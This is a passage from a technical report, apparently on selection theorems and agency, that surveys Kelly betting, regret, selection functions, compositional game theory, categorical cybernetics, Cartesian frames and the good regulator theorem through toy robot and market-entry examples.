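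*Bounded regret* sets a numerical limit on the shortfall. Nayebi divides the shortfall by the best possible score, so the robot that always mops has a regret of 0.08/1.44, or about 6%. But low regret may not be enough for a system that faces competitors. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) measures an investor's regret in the logarithm of wealth, so an investor with a regret of R has e^(−R) times as much money as the benchmark. If R grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds T, the average regret per round goes to zero, which computer scientists would normally call a success. But the investor's wealth relative to the benchmark then shrinks like a power of 1/T. The paper proves that an investor survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. An investor who updates by Bayes' rule can meet this condition if its prior includes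 the true model. If the prior leaves that model out, the slower learner drives the Bayesian from the market instead.

Wentworth expected the most important future theorems to concern broad and robust optima. A design is a *broad optimum* if it still performs well after small changes to its parameters, and a *robust optimum* if it still performs well after small changes to its environment. Wentworth argued that natural selection and gradient descent can find an optimum only if it is fairly broad, because they reach it through neighbouring designs. He expected selection to favour robustness because real selection processes test systems on a finite sample of situations, and that sample keeps changing.

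An optimum can have one of these two properties without the other, as the 20% stake shows. This optimum is broad, because a gambler who stakes 15% or 25% by mistake still grows his wealth at about 93% of the best rate. But if the win probability falls from 0.60 to 0.55, the growth rate at a 20% stake falls to just below zero. A gambler who stakes 10% grows his wealth more slowly with the original coin, at 0.015 per bet, but still grows it at 0.005 per bet with the worse one. If win probabilities drift, cautious gamblers could well outlast those who follow Kelly's rule exactly.

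A theorem can also be about *most optima*. This is probably the strongest form an architectural theorem can take, since a look-up table can match any planner's behaviour and will always be among the optimal designs. The theorem would have to show that such designs are rare. Their rarity depends on how one counts them, and gradient descent does not choose at random from all possible networks. A critic could therefore accept the proof but reject its application by showing that the real process finds designs without the structure more often than one would expect from the count.

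The remaining option is to study the *dynamics* of selection directly. *Economy of Minds* (2026) does this for a market in which language-model agents bid for the chance to work on a problem. Agents that bid more than they can expect to earn eventually go bankrupt, and their replacement pushes the surviving bids towards what the best available specialist is worth. Such results can also show how long selection takes. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) proves that the expected time for the fastest-growing type to overtake another is at least ln(R)/g, where R is how many times larger the other type is at the start and g is the difference between their growth rates. If the gamblers staking 10% begin with a thousand times as much money as those staking 20%, the expected time for the 20% gamblers to overtake them is at least ln(1000)/0.0051, or about 1,360 bets. Even from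 an equal start, the 10% gambler is ahead after 300 bets about one time in five.

### From a better strategy to a selected one

Many selection theorems prove only that a system without the structure could be improved upon. Concluding that selection will produce the improvement requires three further premises, each of which can fail: the set of possible strategies includes the better one, the search can reach it, and the real setting satisfies the theorem's assumptions.

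Brennan and colleagues give an example of a strategy space that is too poor. They consider agents that score the task and the rule of conduct, combine the scores using fixed weights, and convert the result into a probability of choosing the task. If the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task pushes this probability towards 1, even in situations where humans never reward choosing the task. Giving the task zero weight avoids this problem but sacrifices growth in situations where humans often reward that choice. When the environment contains both strict rules and real trade-offs, even the best fixed weights fall short of the growth-optimal policy. Selection among these agents can find the best weights, but it cannot find a policy that none of the agents can express. The same limit applies to markets. The economist Armen Alchian, whom Blume and Easley quote, wrote that the award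 goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf", and selection can likewise favour the most profitable firm when no firm maximises profit.

Selection may also be unable to reach the better strategy even if it exists. Suppose that the mopping robot starts out blind and always mops, for a score of 1.36. Adding only a floor sensor lowers the score to 1.34, because the sensor drains the battery and the robot ignores its readings. Adding only the rule "mop unless the sensor reads clean" lowers the score to 0 if an unconnected input reads as "clean", because the robot then never mops. With both changes it would score 1.42, but a process that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never get there. Evolution can sometimes cross such gaps, for instance when a part is first useful for something else, but whoever applies the theorem has to give a reason to think that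 the gap can be crossed.

Competition creates a further difficulty because a strategy's success can change the conditions that made it good. In a model Blume and Easley describe, firms grow by reinvesting their profits. As some firms expand, prices shift, and this changes which firms are profitable. The process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) similarly concludes that whether less rational traders persist depends on how the types of trader affect each other and on differences in the market frictions they face.

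Changing the setting can change which strategy is best, as Kelly showed with a counterexample to his own rule. Suppose the odds stay the same, but the gambler's wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. His gains then add up instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. With probability 1, he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

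In other settings there is hardly any selection. Haghani and Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, and let them bet for half an hour on a coin that they were told would land heads 60% of the time. Eighteen of them bet everything on a single flip at some point, and 28% of all the players went bust. Those who kept playing did not converge on better strategies. These results do not conflict with Kelly's theorem. Thirty minutes is a short time, and the experimenters capped winnings at $250, which changes the best strategy. More importantly, no process transferred the losers' money to better players or replaced the losers with copies of the winners.

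Financial markets come much closer to Kelly's assumptions but can still fail to meet them. Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that, other things being equal, markets favour traders who learn the truth, provided the markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. In an incomplete market, irrationally optimistic traders may push an asset's price so high that well-informed traders prefer to spend more now and save less. This is the right choice given the price, but their share of total wealth can then shrink to nothing.

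## Agents as functions from models to actions

Kelly's gambler can follow the growth-optimal rule without predicting how a bet will affect his wealth. A selection theorem can show that a system acts because of the consequences it expects only if the theorem's type signature includes consequences. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a very short signature of this kind in *(A → B) → A*, a post he described as a rant that would contain type errors.

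A is a set of actions and B is a set of outcomes. A function A → B is a model because it gives an outcome for each action. The agent takes such a model and returns an action. The model includes the outcomes of actions the agent will not take, so the agent can compare mopping with waiting before doing either. A policy of type state → action takes only a state as input, so its type does not represent this comparison.

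### Functions and causes

Garrabrant meant the arrows mainly as causes. The inner arrow means that the action brings about the outcome, and the outer arrow means that this relationship brings about the action. For example, the robot mops because mopping leads to a clean floor. He called this consequentialism, or doing things on purpose. If the arrows are functions instead, the type describes a program that takes a table of predicted outcomes and returns an action.

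These two readings differ when the model is wrong. Suppose that according to the robot's model f, mopping cleans the floor, but the stain is paint and under the true map t the floor stays dirty whatever the robot does. A commenter on the post pointed out that if k is the robot's way of choosing, then f(k(f)) is the outcome it aims at and t(k(f)) is the outcome it gets. The robot fits the functional reading but not the causal one, because mopping does not clean this floor and so cannot be acting as a cause.

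In the causal reading, the action depends on a *model* of later events, not on the events themselves. Wentworth uses this distinction to resolve an apparent circularity, in which the robot mops at nine because the floor will be clean at five past, and the floor will be clean because the robot mops. The robot's prediction already exists before nine. If someone knocks over a plant at two minutes past, the floor ends up dirty, but the robot has still mopped. Wentworth calls this arrangement a "strange loop", a phrase borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter, although its causal diagram contains no loop.

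### Selection functions and quantifiers

Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva had already worked out much of the mathematics of this type, mostly for use in logic and the theory of computation. Escardó and Oliva, in *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, introduce it with a driver choosing where to buy petrol. X is the set of options, R is the set of outcomes, and a function p : X → R gives the price at each petrol station. A *selection function* is any function

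ε : (X → R) → X.

"Selection" here means picking an option, not evolution or training. When prices change, p changes and the driver may go somewhere else, but the selection function "take the cheapest" stays the same. The driver could also use it to choose a hotel or a pair of trousers.

A *quantifier* has the type φ : (X → R) → R, so it returns an outcome instead of an option. The name comes from logic, where "every" takes a property of things and returns true or false. Escardó and Oliva (2009), in *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction*, connect the two ideas with one equation. A selection function ε *attains* the quantifier φ if, for every p,

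φ(p) = p(ε(p)).

The standard example is argmax, which returns the best option, and max, which returns the value of the best option. Suppose the robot can mop, sweep or wait, and p assigns these the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Then argmax(p) is "mop", max(p) is 0.6, and p("mop") is also 0.6, as the equation requires. If the mop head falls off, mopping only drains the battery, and the value of mopping drops to −0.2. Now argmax returns "sweep" and max returns 0.2.

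Some quantifiers have no selection function. The average of the robot's three original values is about 0.27, for example, and none of its options has that value. But Escardó and Oliva point out that, by the mean value theorem, any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 equals its average at some point. A selection function can return such a point, attaining the average without maximising or minimising anything.

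Every selection function ε determines a quantifier, which maps p to p(ε(p)), but a quantifier does not always determine a selection function. Someone may also know what an agent will bring about without knowing how. Another of Garrabrant's commenters gave the example of predicting that Kasparov will win a chess match without being able to predict his moves.

### Choice rules that do not maximise

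The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often *satisfice*, meaning they accept an option that is good enough. A robot that considers sweeping first and accepts anything worth at least 0.1 will sweep, even though mopping is worth three times as much. It needs a fallback, such as waiting, for when nothing reaches the threshold.

*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018) describes a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. If the bottles cost £20, £30 and £45, he orders the £30 bottle. If the £45 bottle then sells out, he orders the £20 bottle. No fixed ranking of the bottles produces both choices, because the first puts the £30 bottle above the £20 bottle and the second puts it below.

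A stranger rule appears in Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Game Theory*. Three judges vote for one of two contestants, say Ada and Bea, and the majority wins. One judge doesn't care who wins as long as she has voted for the winner. Her options and the outcomes are the same set, so her situation is a function p : X → X from her vote to the winner. The votes that satisfy her are the fixed points of this function:

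fix(p) = {x ∈ X : p(x) = x}.

If the other two judges both vote for Ada, Ada wins whatever this judge does, and only a vote for Ada is a fixed point. If the others split, this judge's vote decides the contest and both votes are fixed points. If the prize went to the contestant with *fewer* votes and the others split, whoever this judge voted for would lose, so there would be no fixed point. Hedges and colleagues let the rule return every option in that case.

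When the other judges both back Ada, this judge's two possible votes lead to the same winner, but only one of those votes is acceptable to the judge. No utility function over winners can reproduce this, because any such function would assign the two votes equal utility.

The fixed-point rule sometimes has two answers, and so does argmax. If mopping and sweeping were both worth 0.6, a function that had to return a single action would need a way to break the tie, and an observer could mistake the tie-break for a preference. Hedges and colleagues therefore let a selection function return a set of acceptable options and a quantifier return a set of acceptable outcomes:

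ε : (X → R) → P(X), φ : (X → R) → P(R).

P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. Attainment now means that whenever x is in ε(p), p(x) is in φ(p), so acceptable options lead to acceptable outcomes. Sets can also represent incomplete preferences. An agent that prefers A to B but cannot compare C with either selects {A, C}, whereas a single utility function would have to rank C relative to A and B.

A set of options does not show how likely each one is. Oliva's slides, *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2025), use a more general form, (X → R) → TX, where T can stand for sets or for probability distributions. In programming-language research, *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (2025) presents a way for programmers to define their own choice rules instead of relying on optimal choice, which requires perfect knowledge of the available choices.

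All these rules can be recast as maximisation by describing the outcomes differently. The judge maximises a utility function if an outcome is the full list of votes, and the diner does if an outcome includes the bottle's place in the price order. Hedges and colleagues accept this in the diner's case but reply that it gives a different causal account of his behaviour. The fixed-point description is also more practical because it applies unchanged to a panel of twenty judges, while a table of payoffs must be rewritten. These examples show that starting from (A → B) → A does not yet assume a utility function, but they are not evidence that evolution or training produces systems with such rules.

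### Choices that ignore the model

The type rules out very little. Suppose there are three actions, and each leads to either a good or a bad outcome. There are then 2³ = 8 possible models and 3⁸ = 6,561 functions from models to actions. Only 72 of these get a good outcome whenever one is available.

Three of the 6,561 functions return the same action for every model. The robot that always mops is one of them, with ε(p) = "mop" for every p. It has the type (A → B) → A but does not use its model. A rock also has this type if lying still counts as an action, so having the type is not enough to make something an agent.

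This failure is related to Wadler's theorems about polymorphic functions. A function that works for *every* type of outcome cannot tell good outcomes from bad ones, so it must return the same action whatever the model predicts. A commenter on *(A → B) → A* made the same point, saying that someone who already has an action can implement exactly one chooser, which always selects that action. Any agent that responds to its model must therefore use specific knowledge about outcomes that the type does not supply.

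A minimal additional requirement is that the choice sometimes changes, so that ε(p) ≠ ε(p′) for some models p and p′. This is still too weak, because it would be satisfied by a robot that always mops except when its model assigns mopping a value of exactly 0.37. A better condition specifies a goal and a class of models, and requires the choice to change across that class in the way needed to pursue the goal. For example, the robot might have to stop mopping whenever waiting is the better option according to its model.

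*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition along these lines, in which agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Suppose a night cleaner starts washing the floor whatever the robot does. A robot wired to mop will carry on, but one that chooses by consulting a model will stop and save its battery, provided it finds out about the cleaner. The two may have behaved identically until then. *Agency from a Causal Perspective* treats this kind of adaptation as the most important mark of goal-directed agents, which "do things for reasons".

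The test is harder to apply because it requires that the system find out about the change. A robot that never learns about the cleaner will keep mopping because its model is outdated, and an observer could not tell it apart from the wired one. Failing to adapt to a change is therefore weak evidence that a system has no model, unless the system had a chance to observe the change.

It can also be unclear what is adapting. If the manufacturer hears about the cleaner and ships a robot that never mops, the manufacturer has adapted, not the robot. Similarly, a training process can adapt instead of the system it trains. Garrabrant noted that gradient descent looks roughly like (∂X → ∂R) → ∂X, since it takes a map from small changes in the parameters to small changes in the loss and returns a small change in the parameters. The type may therefore fit a selection process better than it fits the resulting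 system.

Garrabrant concluded from the type that the outer arrow must lose information. In the small example above, there are eight models and only three actions, so some models must lead to the same action. Lawvere's fixed point theorem extends this to infinite sets, provided B has more than one element. The loss of information matters to anyone trying to recover a model from behaviour. A single choice among three actions can separate the eight models into at most three groups, so an observer needs to see the agent choose under several goals, as Richens and colleagues do. One reader thought Garrabrant's conclusion was too weak to be useful, since everyone knows that two different functions can have their maximum in the same place.

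### Observation, learning and probability

Wentworth noted that (A → B) → A leaves out a lot of other type information, including what kinds of things the actions and outcomes are. The choice of outcomes determines whether an agent's preferences are in the model or in ε. If B is the set of conditions a room can be in, the model describes only the world, and the preference for clean rooms is in ε. An experimenter could learn ε by putting the robot in different rooms and watching what it does. If B is a set of utilities, the preferences are already in the model, and ε is argmax for every maximising agent. The experimenter would then need to know what the robot wants before varying the model.

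The type (A → B) → A also has no place for observations. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* uses a fuller description, in which the agent has an internal state i as well as an action a. After acting, the agent receives an observation o drawn from observe(e′, a), where e′ is a state of the environment, and moves to a new internal state drawn from orient(o, i). The type (A → B) → A covers at most the step from internal state to action.

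Uncertainty is easier to add. Let ΔB be the set of probability distributions over B. The agent's type becomes

ε : (A → ΔB) → A,

so that each action comes with a forecast instead of a definite outcome. An alternative is Δ(A → B) → A, where the agent has a probability for each complete model. This keeps more information. If a prize is behind one of two doors, the first version records a probability of one half for each door. The second also records that if the prize isn't behind the left door, it must be behind the right one. That makes no difference to someone who opens only one door, but it does to someone who may open both.

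Neither version explains where the forecast comes from. A proposal from 2022 adds a second selection function, which chooses the forecast. At time t, a loss function ℓ_t scores every possible forecast against the observations so far. The learning part of the agent takes this loss function and returns a forecast:

ψ_t : ((A → ΔB) → ℝ) → (A → ΔB).

This is the type (X → R) → X again, with forecasts as the options and real numbers as the outcomes. The agent is now the pair of ε and ψ, and its action at time t is

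a_t = ε(ψ_t(ℓ_t)).

The mopping robot with a camera fits this description. After one mopping, if the camera reads "dirty", a good ψ returns a forecast in which the floor ends up clean with probability 0.89 if the robot mops again and 0.42 if it waits. If the camera reads "clean", the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.87. As before, the robot mops in the first case and waits in the second, but ε is the same in both and only the forecast differs.

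The constant-function problem now applies to each part. A ψ that returns the same forecast for every loss function learns nothing, however good ε is. The proposal also relies on someone outside the agent to turn observations into a loss function. Because the robot acts on its current forecast, it has no reason to check under the rug unless B includes what it would learn by looking.

A and B are still given in advance, and the type doesn't explain why "mop" should count as one action or "clean" as one outcome. Wentworth hopes to derive such models from physics through the theory of abstraction that comes first in his plan.

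## Games, feedback and composed agents in category theory

A selection function describes an agent that faces a fixed map from options to outcomes. When several agents interact, each one's map depends on what the others do. Hedges and colleagues represent this situation as a *higher-order game*, which for n players is a list

(ε₁, …, εₙ, q).

The outcome function q : X₁ × … × Xₙ → R takes one choice from each player and returns the outcome. The selection function εᵢ : (Xᵢ → R) → P(Xᵢ) describes player i. Since the rules are all in q and the players' goals are all in the selection functions, a modeller can change one player's goal without changing the rules, or move a player into a different game. Ordinary game theory is the special case where outcomes are lists of payoffs and each player's selection function is argmax on their own payoff.

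### Backward induction in an entry game

Suppose one firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself, and another, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter. If the entrant does, the incumbent can fight with a price war or accommodate it. The entrant's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Fight | Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Out | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| In | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |

The *product of selection functions*, which Escardó and Oliva introduced, combines two players who move in turn. Let ε describe the player who moves first and δ the player who sees that move and replies. In the form given by Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, the product is

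b(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y))
a = ε(x ↦ q(x, b(x)))
(ε ⊗ δ)(q) = (a, b(a)).

The function b gives the incumbent's reply to each possible first move. After In, the incumbent compares −1 with 1, so b(In) is Accommodate. After Out, it gets 2 either way, so b(Out) could be either reply. The entrant then compares 0 for staying out with 1 for entering, so the product returns (In, Accommodate).

This is backward induction, the standard method for games in which players take turns and see every earlier move. If all the players maximise, the result is the sequence of moves played in a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, where each player's plan is best at every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. The product also has the type of a selection function, (X × Y → R) → X × Y, so a modeller can combine it with a third player in the same way.

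Backward induction normally starts from the last move, but Escardó and Oliva proved that the product of selection functions works even in endless games, provided the payoffs are continuous, which roughly means that finitely many rounds determine them to any given precision. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) builds on this to compute approximate equilibria of the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in that round, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cutting the game off after a large, known number of rounds would change the answer, because backward induction would then lead to defection throughout, whereas endless repetition can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough.

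A harder problem arises when a later player is indifferent. Suppose the incumbent gets 1 after entry whether it fights or accommodates, and the entrant's payoffs stay the same. The entrant should enter if it expects accommodation and stay out if it expects a fight, so the game has subgame perfect equilibria with and without entry. If δ returns the whole set {Fight, Accommodate}, the product has to merge the two outcomes into one before the entrant chooses. Taking the better outcome for the entrant makes it enter, and taking the worse one makes it stay out. Bolt and colleagues prove that no way of merging outcomes recovers exactly the subgame perfect plays in every game.

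They also show that, for selection functions that meet two further conditions, the product returns every play in which each player's move is acceptable under some plausible hypothesis about how later players will behave. The hypothesis may be wrong, as when a firm enters a market hoping the incumbent will accommodate it, but the incumbent starts a price war.

### Selection equilibrium

If the two firms choose simultaneously, neither can reply to the other. Hedges and colleagues test a combination of choices by holding all but one player's choice fixed and asking whether that player's selection function accepts what the player is doing. The combination (x₁, …, xₙ) is a *selection equilibrium* if, for every player i,

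xᵢ ∈ εᵢ(x′ ↦ q(x₁, …, x′, …, xₙ)),

where x′ takes the place of xᵢ. For players who maximise, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone.

The simultaneous entry game has two such equilibria, (In, Accommodate) and (Out, Fight). In the second, the entrant stays out because it would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent has no reason to change because it gets 2 whichever action it chooses. The incumbent's threat to fight keeps the entrant out, so the incumbent never has to act on it.

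Selection equilibrium tests players' choices as well as outcomes, which matters when players care about how an outcome comes about. Suppose the judge who wants to have voted for the winner votes for Bea while the other two vote for Ada. A test based only on outcomes would accept her vote, because Ada would also have won if she had voted the way she prefers. Selection equilibrium rejects it because she voted for the loser. Hedges and colleagues prove that every selection equilibrium also passes the outcome test, so selection equilibrium is the stricter condition.

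### Open games

Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, set out to build large games from small ones, as programmers build software from modules. Their building block is an *open game*, a part of a game with connections to whatever surrounds it. An open game G : (X, S) → (Y, R) has four components:

- a set Σ of strategies;
- a *play* function P : Σ × X → Y, which turns an observation into a move;
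- a *coplay* function C : Σ × X × R → S, which passes payoffs back to whoever moved earlier;
- a *best-response* function B, which takes an observation and a map k : Y → R from moves to payoffs, and determines which strategies are best responses to which.

The entry game splits into two open games. One contains only the entrant, which sends out a move x and receives a payoff. The other is the market, which contains the incumbent. The market receives x, the incumbent replies according to its strategy τ, and the coplay function sends back q₁(x, τ(x)), where q₁ is the entrant's payoff function.

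Sequential composition connects the market's returned payoff to the entrant's input. With the incumbent's strategy held fixed, the entrant then faces an ordinary decision problem. If σ is the entrant's move, the pair (σ, τ) is an equilibrium when

σ ∈ argmaxₓ q₁(x, τ(x)) and τ(σ) ∈ argmax_y q₂(σ, y).

The condition on the incumbent covers only its reply to the move the entrant actually makes. If the entrant stays out, an incumbent that would fight after entry still meets the condition, because both replies to Out give it a payoff of 2. The empty threat therefore survives here even though the incumbent moves second. Ghani and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium is weaker than subgame perfection. The product of selection functions eliminates the threat because it computes the incumbent's reply to In whether or not the entrant chooses In.

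A selection process that rewards only actual results would also miss this flaw, because as long as nobody enters, an incumbent that would start a ruinous price war earns the same as one that would accommodate.

Parallel composition puts two open games side by side, and each player chooses while the other's strategy is held fixed. Ghani and colleagues combine the two operations in an example where a monopolist sets the price of tyres, then two car manufacturers see the price and simultaneously decide how much to produce.

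These operations are why the report's subject calls for category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for joining an arrow X → Y to an arrow Y → Z. Here the arrows are open games, and an object is a pair such as ({Out, In}, ℝ), which lists what crosses a boundary in each direction. The category is *monoidal*, meaning that arrows can also be placed side by side.

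To make the composition rules hold exactly, Ghani and colleagues treat two open games as the same if their strategies match up one to one, with the same play, coplay and best responses. Under this definition, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player should defect whatever the other does, is the same as a game in which one player picks a number from 1 to 4 and prefers 4. A more elaborate construction avoids this, but the example shows that a description can determine the best responses without specifying how many agents there are.

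Composing agents can also produce a different kind of agent. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Two players who each maximise their own payoff both defect, but a single agent maximising their total payoff would have both cooperate. Ghani and colleagues conclude that a pair of maximisers, taken as one agent, need not maximise. A theorem that selection produces maximisers would therefore not automatically extend to the firms or societies they form.

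### Agents that control parameters

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) separates the players from the rules, which open games mix together. Cybernetics is the study of control by feedback, and the paper's framework describes processes that exchange information with an environment in one direction and with a controller in another.

The market from the entry game can introduce the terms. If the incumbent's strategy is fixed, the market is a *lens*, a pair of functions that pass information forwards and backwards. Here the entrant's move goes forwards and its payoff comes back. To compute this payoff, the market has to remember which move the entrant made, and an *optic* is a generalisation of a lens that makes such memory explicit. A *parametrised optic* has an extra input and an extra output for a controller:

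forward: Ω × X → M × Y
backward: M × R → ℧ × S.

In the market example, X contains the entrant's moves, S the entrant's payoffs and M the memory. Ω contains the incumbent's strategies and ℧ the payoffs the incumbent receives. Nothing lies beyond the market, so Y and R are trivial. The incumbent, as an agent, is now whatever chooses an element of Ω based on what comes back through ℧. In a game, this is a selection function.

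*Reparametrisation* changes who controls the parameters and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Suppose one owner buys both firms and maximises their total profit. The total is −2 if the entrant goes in and the incumbent fights, and 2 otherwise, so the owner accepts every combination except that one. The two separate firms, choosing simultaneously, accepted only (In, Accommodate) and (Out, Fight). In the prisoner's dilemma, the solutions for a single owner and for two separate players do not overlap.

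Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, show that the boundary between agents matters even if their payoffs are identical. They describe a game with three players, two of whom always receive the same payoff. The players are in equilibrium because none of them can gain by changing only their own move. If the two players with the same payoff are merged into one, that player can do better by changing both moves together. They also warn of the "highly non-compositional nature of selection functions". Most ways of combining the rules of games do not carry over correctly to the players' selection functions, so a modeller usually has to assemble the rules first and add the players' goals afterwards.

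An agent can also improve its parameter gradually instead of choosing the best one. A neural network is a parametrised process in which predictions go forwards and information about errors comes back. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues represent gradient descent as a lens that passes the parameters forwards unchanged and returns updated parameters when the gradient comes back. *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (2021) builds the model, the optimiser, the error measure and the learning rate from parametrised lenses.

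Two such learners can play the entry game. Let p be the probability that the entrant goes in, and s the probability that the incumbent accommodates entry. The expected payoffs are

entrant: p(2s − 1)
incumbent: 2(1 − p) + p(2s − 1).

The entrant's gradient is 2s − 1 and the incumbent's is 2p. Suppose each firm repeatedly adds 0.1 times its gradient to its own probability, staying between 0 and 1. If they start at p = 0.5 and s = 0.2, the entrant's probability of entering falls for four steps, to about 0.37. By then the incumbent is accommodating more than half the time, so p starts to increase, and both probabilities rise to 1. If they start at p = 0.1 and s = 0.1, p falls to zero after two steps. The incumbent's gradient is then zero, so it keeps threatening to fight about 88% of the time. With very small steps, the firms reach (In, Accommodate) if the starting values of p and s add up to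 more than one half. If they add up to less, the entrant ends up staying out and the threat remains.

Backward induction rules out the threat, but learning can preserve it indefinitely. Both runs have the same categorical description, so that description alone is not enough to predict which kind of incumbent will result.

The framework also covers reinforcement learning. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, start from *value iteration*, a method for estimating how much reward to expect from each state. For a fixed policy, one step of a Markov decision process is an optic. Its forward part maps the current state to the next state, and its backward part maps the next state's value v to r + γv, where r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. Attaching this optic to the front of an estimate of the values gives a better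 estimate.

The mopping robot's best score comes from doing this twice, starting from an estimate of zero for both states. Attaching one step gives 0.6 for a dirty floor and 0.9 for a clean one, and attaching another gives the total of 1.44 for a dirty floor. Value iteration alternates this operation with updating the policy to choose the action that looks best under the current estimate.

Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show that several major families of algorithms are extreme cases of one construction, which they take as strong evidence that the approach is natural. But the families include dynamic programming, which assumes a perfect model of the environment, and Monte Carlo methods, which assume no knowledge of its dynamics and average the rewards from trial runs. A system can therefore fit the framework with or without a world model, and whether it has one is among the things a selection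 theorem would need to establish.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, who proposed (A → B) → A, also developed a different account of the boundary between an agent and its environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a *Cartesian frame* over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·). The set A contains the agent's options, the set E contains the possible states of the environment, and a · e is the world that results from option a in environment e.

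The entrant's frame in the simultaneous game is the payoff table with worlds in place of numbers. Both cells in the top row contain "monopoly", and the bottom row contains "price war" and "shared market". Swapping rows and columns makes the incumbent the agent and the entrant part of its environment.

If the incumbent moves second, it has four strategies, one for each pair of replies to Out and In, so the entrant's frame has four columns. But the reply to Out doesn't affect the outcome, so the columns form two identical pairs. Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames as equivalent if they differ only by duplicate rows or columns, and merging the duplicates gives the frame of the simultaneous game. The merged frame doesn't record the order of the moves, which backward induction used to eliminate the threat.

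What counts as part of the environment also depends on how finely one describes the world. Suppose a regulator records only how many firms are in the market. A price war and a shared market are then the same world, so the two columns become identical. The incumbent's choice disappears from the frame, and the entrant alone determines the outcome.

Maps between frames run in two directions, as lenses do. A map from (A, E, ·) to (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions g : A → B and h : F → E such that

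a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every a in A and f in F. It translates the agent's options forwards and the environment's states backwards. Unlike in an open game, however, no payoff comes back, because frames say nothing about what the agent wants.

Garrabrant and colleagues use these maps to define when one agent is a *subagent* of another. An *additive* subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, as an agent does after making a commitment. If the incumbent signs a contract obliging it to fight any entrant, it becomes an additive subagent of its former self. An entrant that knows about the contract will stay out, and the incumbent will earn 2 instead of 1. Competition could therefore favour an agent that has lost an option, if its rivals know about the loss.

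A *multiplicative* subagent is like one member of a team. If one department of the incumbent sets prices and another handles advertising, each treats the other as part of its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relationship can be built from these two kinds. Whenever C₀ is a subagent of C₁, there is an intermediate agent C₂ that has some or all of C₁'s options and has C₀ as a multiplicative subagent.

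The framework's "most fundamental building block" is "that an agent can freely choose" among its options. It does not explain which physical systems have options in this sense. It also has no probabilities, and adding them is left to future work, so it cannot yet express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility.

### What selection would have to produce

Wentworth asks three questions about type signatures, and these frameworks best answer the one about interfaces. A parametrised optic has places for observations, memory, feedback and other agents, none of which appear in (A → B) → A. It also has exact rules for connecting systems. Someone could use this language to state precisely the conclusion of a selection theorem about a firm with several departments or a network made of smaller networks.

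They help much less with embedding. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues write that agency is "a property of the *model* of a system", not of the system itself. In their mathematics, a parametrised process is an ordinary process with its inputs arranged differently. A modeller can treat the incumbent's replies as a parameter that an agent controls or as a fixed feature of the market, and the choice doesn't change the firm. A theorem that selection produces systems that *can* be described as parametrised optics would be close to empty, because that description depends on the modeller's choice, just as an observer can choose to attribute beliefs to a rock.

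None of the theorems above assumes a selection pressure. They start with agents of a given kind and derive what happens when those agents play, learn or combine. Newer work extends the mathematics to more systems. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) adds approximation to open games, which matters because no real agent optimises exactly. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) proves that a class of maps it calls process functions forms a category. Both papers improve the tools for describing and composing agents, but neither shows that evolution, training or competition would produce the structures described.

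A theorem that showed this would have to fix the agent's boundary in advance and make a claim about what lies inside it. For the incumbent, the claim might be that any firm that does well against a wide range of entrants, including some that actually enter, has a part that receives information about profits and adjusts the firm's replies. The proof would have to rule out a firm that succeeds with a fixed list of replies, which is possible only if no single list works well against every entrant in the range.

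## The good regulator theorem and its repair

A firm whose fixed reply happens to work against every rival does not need a model of its rivals. The best-known theorem linking success to models, from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), runs into the same difficulty. The theorem is much weaker than what Conant and Ashby set out to show, which was that anyone who wants to control a system has to model it. They also concluded that "there can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

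### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R jointly determine through a fixed function ψ:

Z = ψ(R, S).

In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R covers events in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. D stands for disturbances such as wind, but the proof doesn't use it. The proof describes the regulator by the probabilities p(R | S), which amounts to assuming that the regulator observes the state perfectly.

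Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when it minimises the entropy of the outcome,

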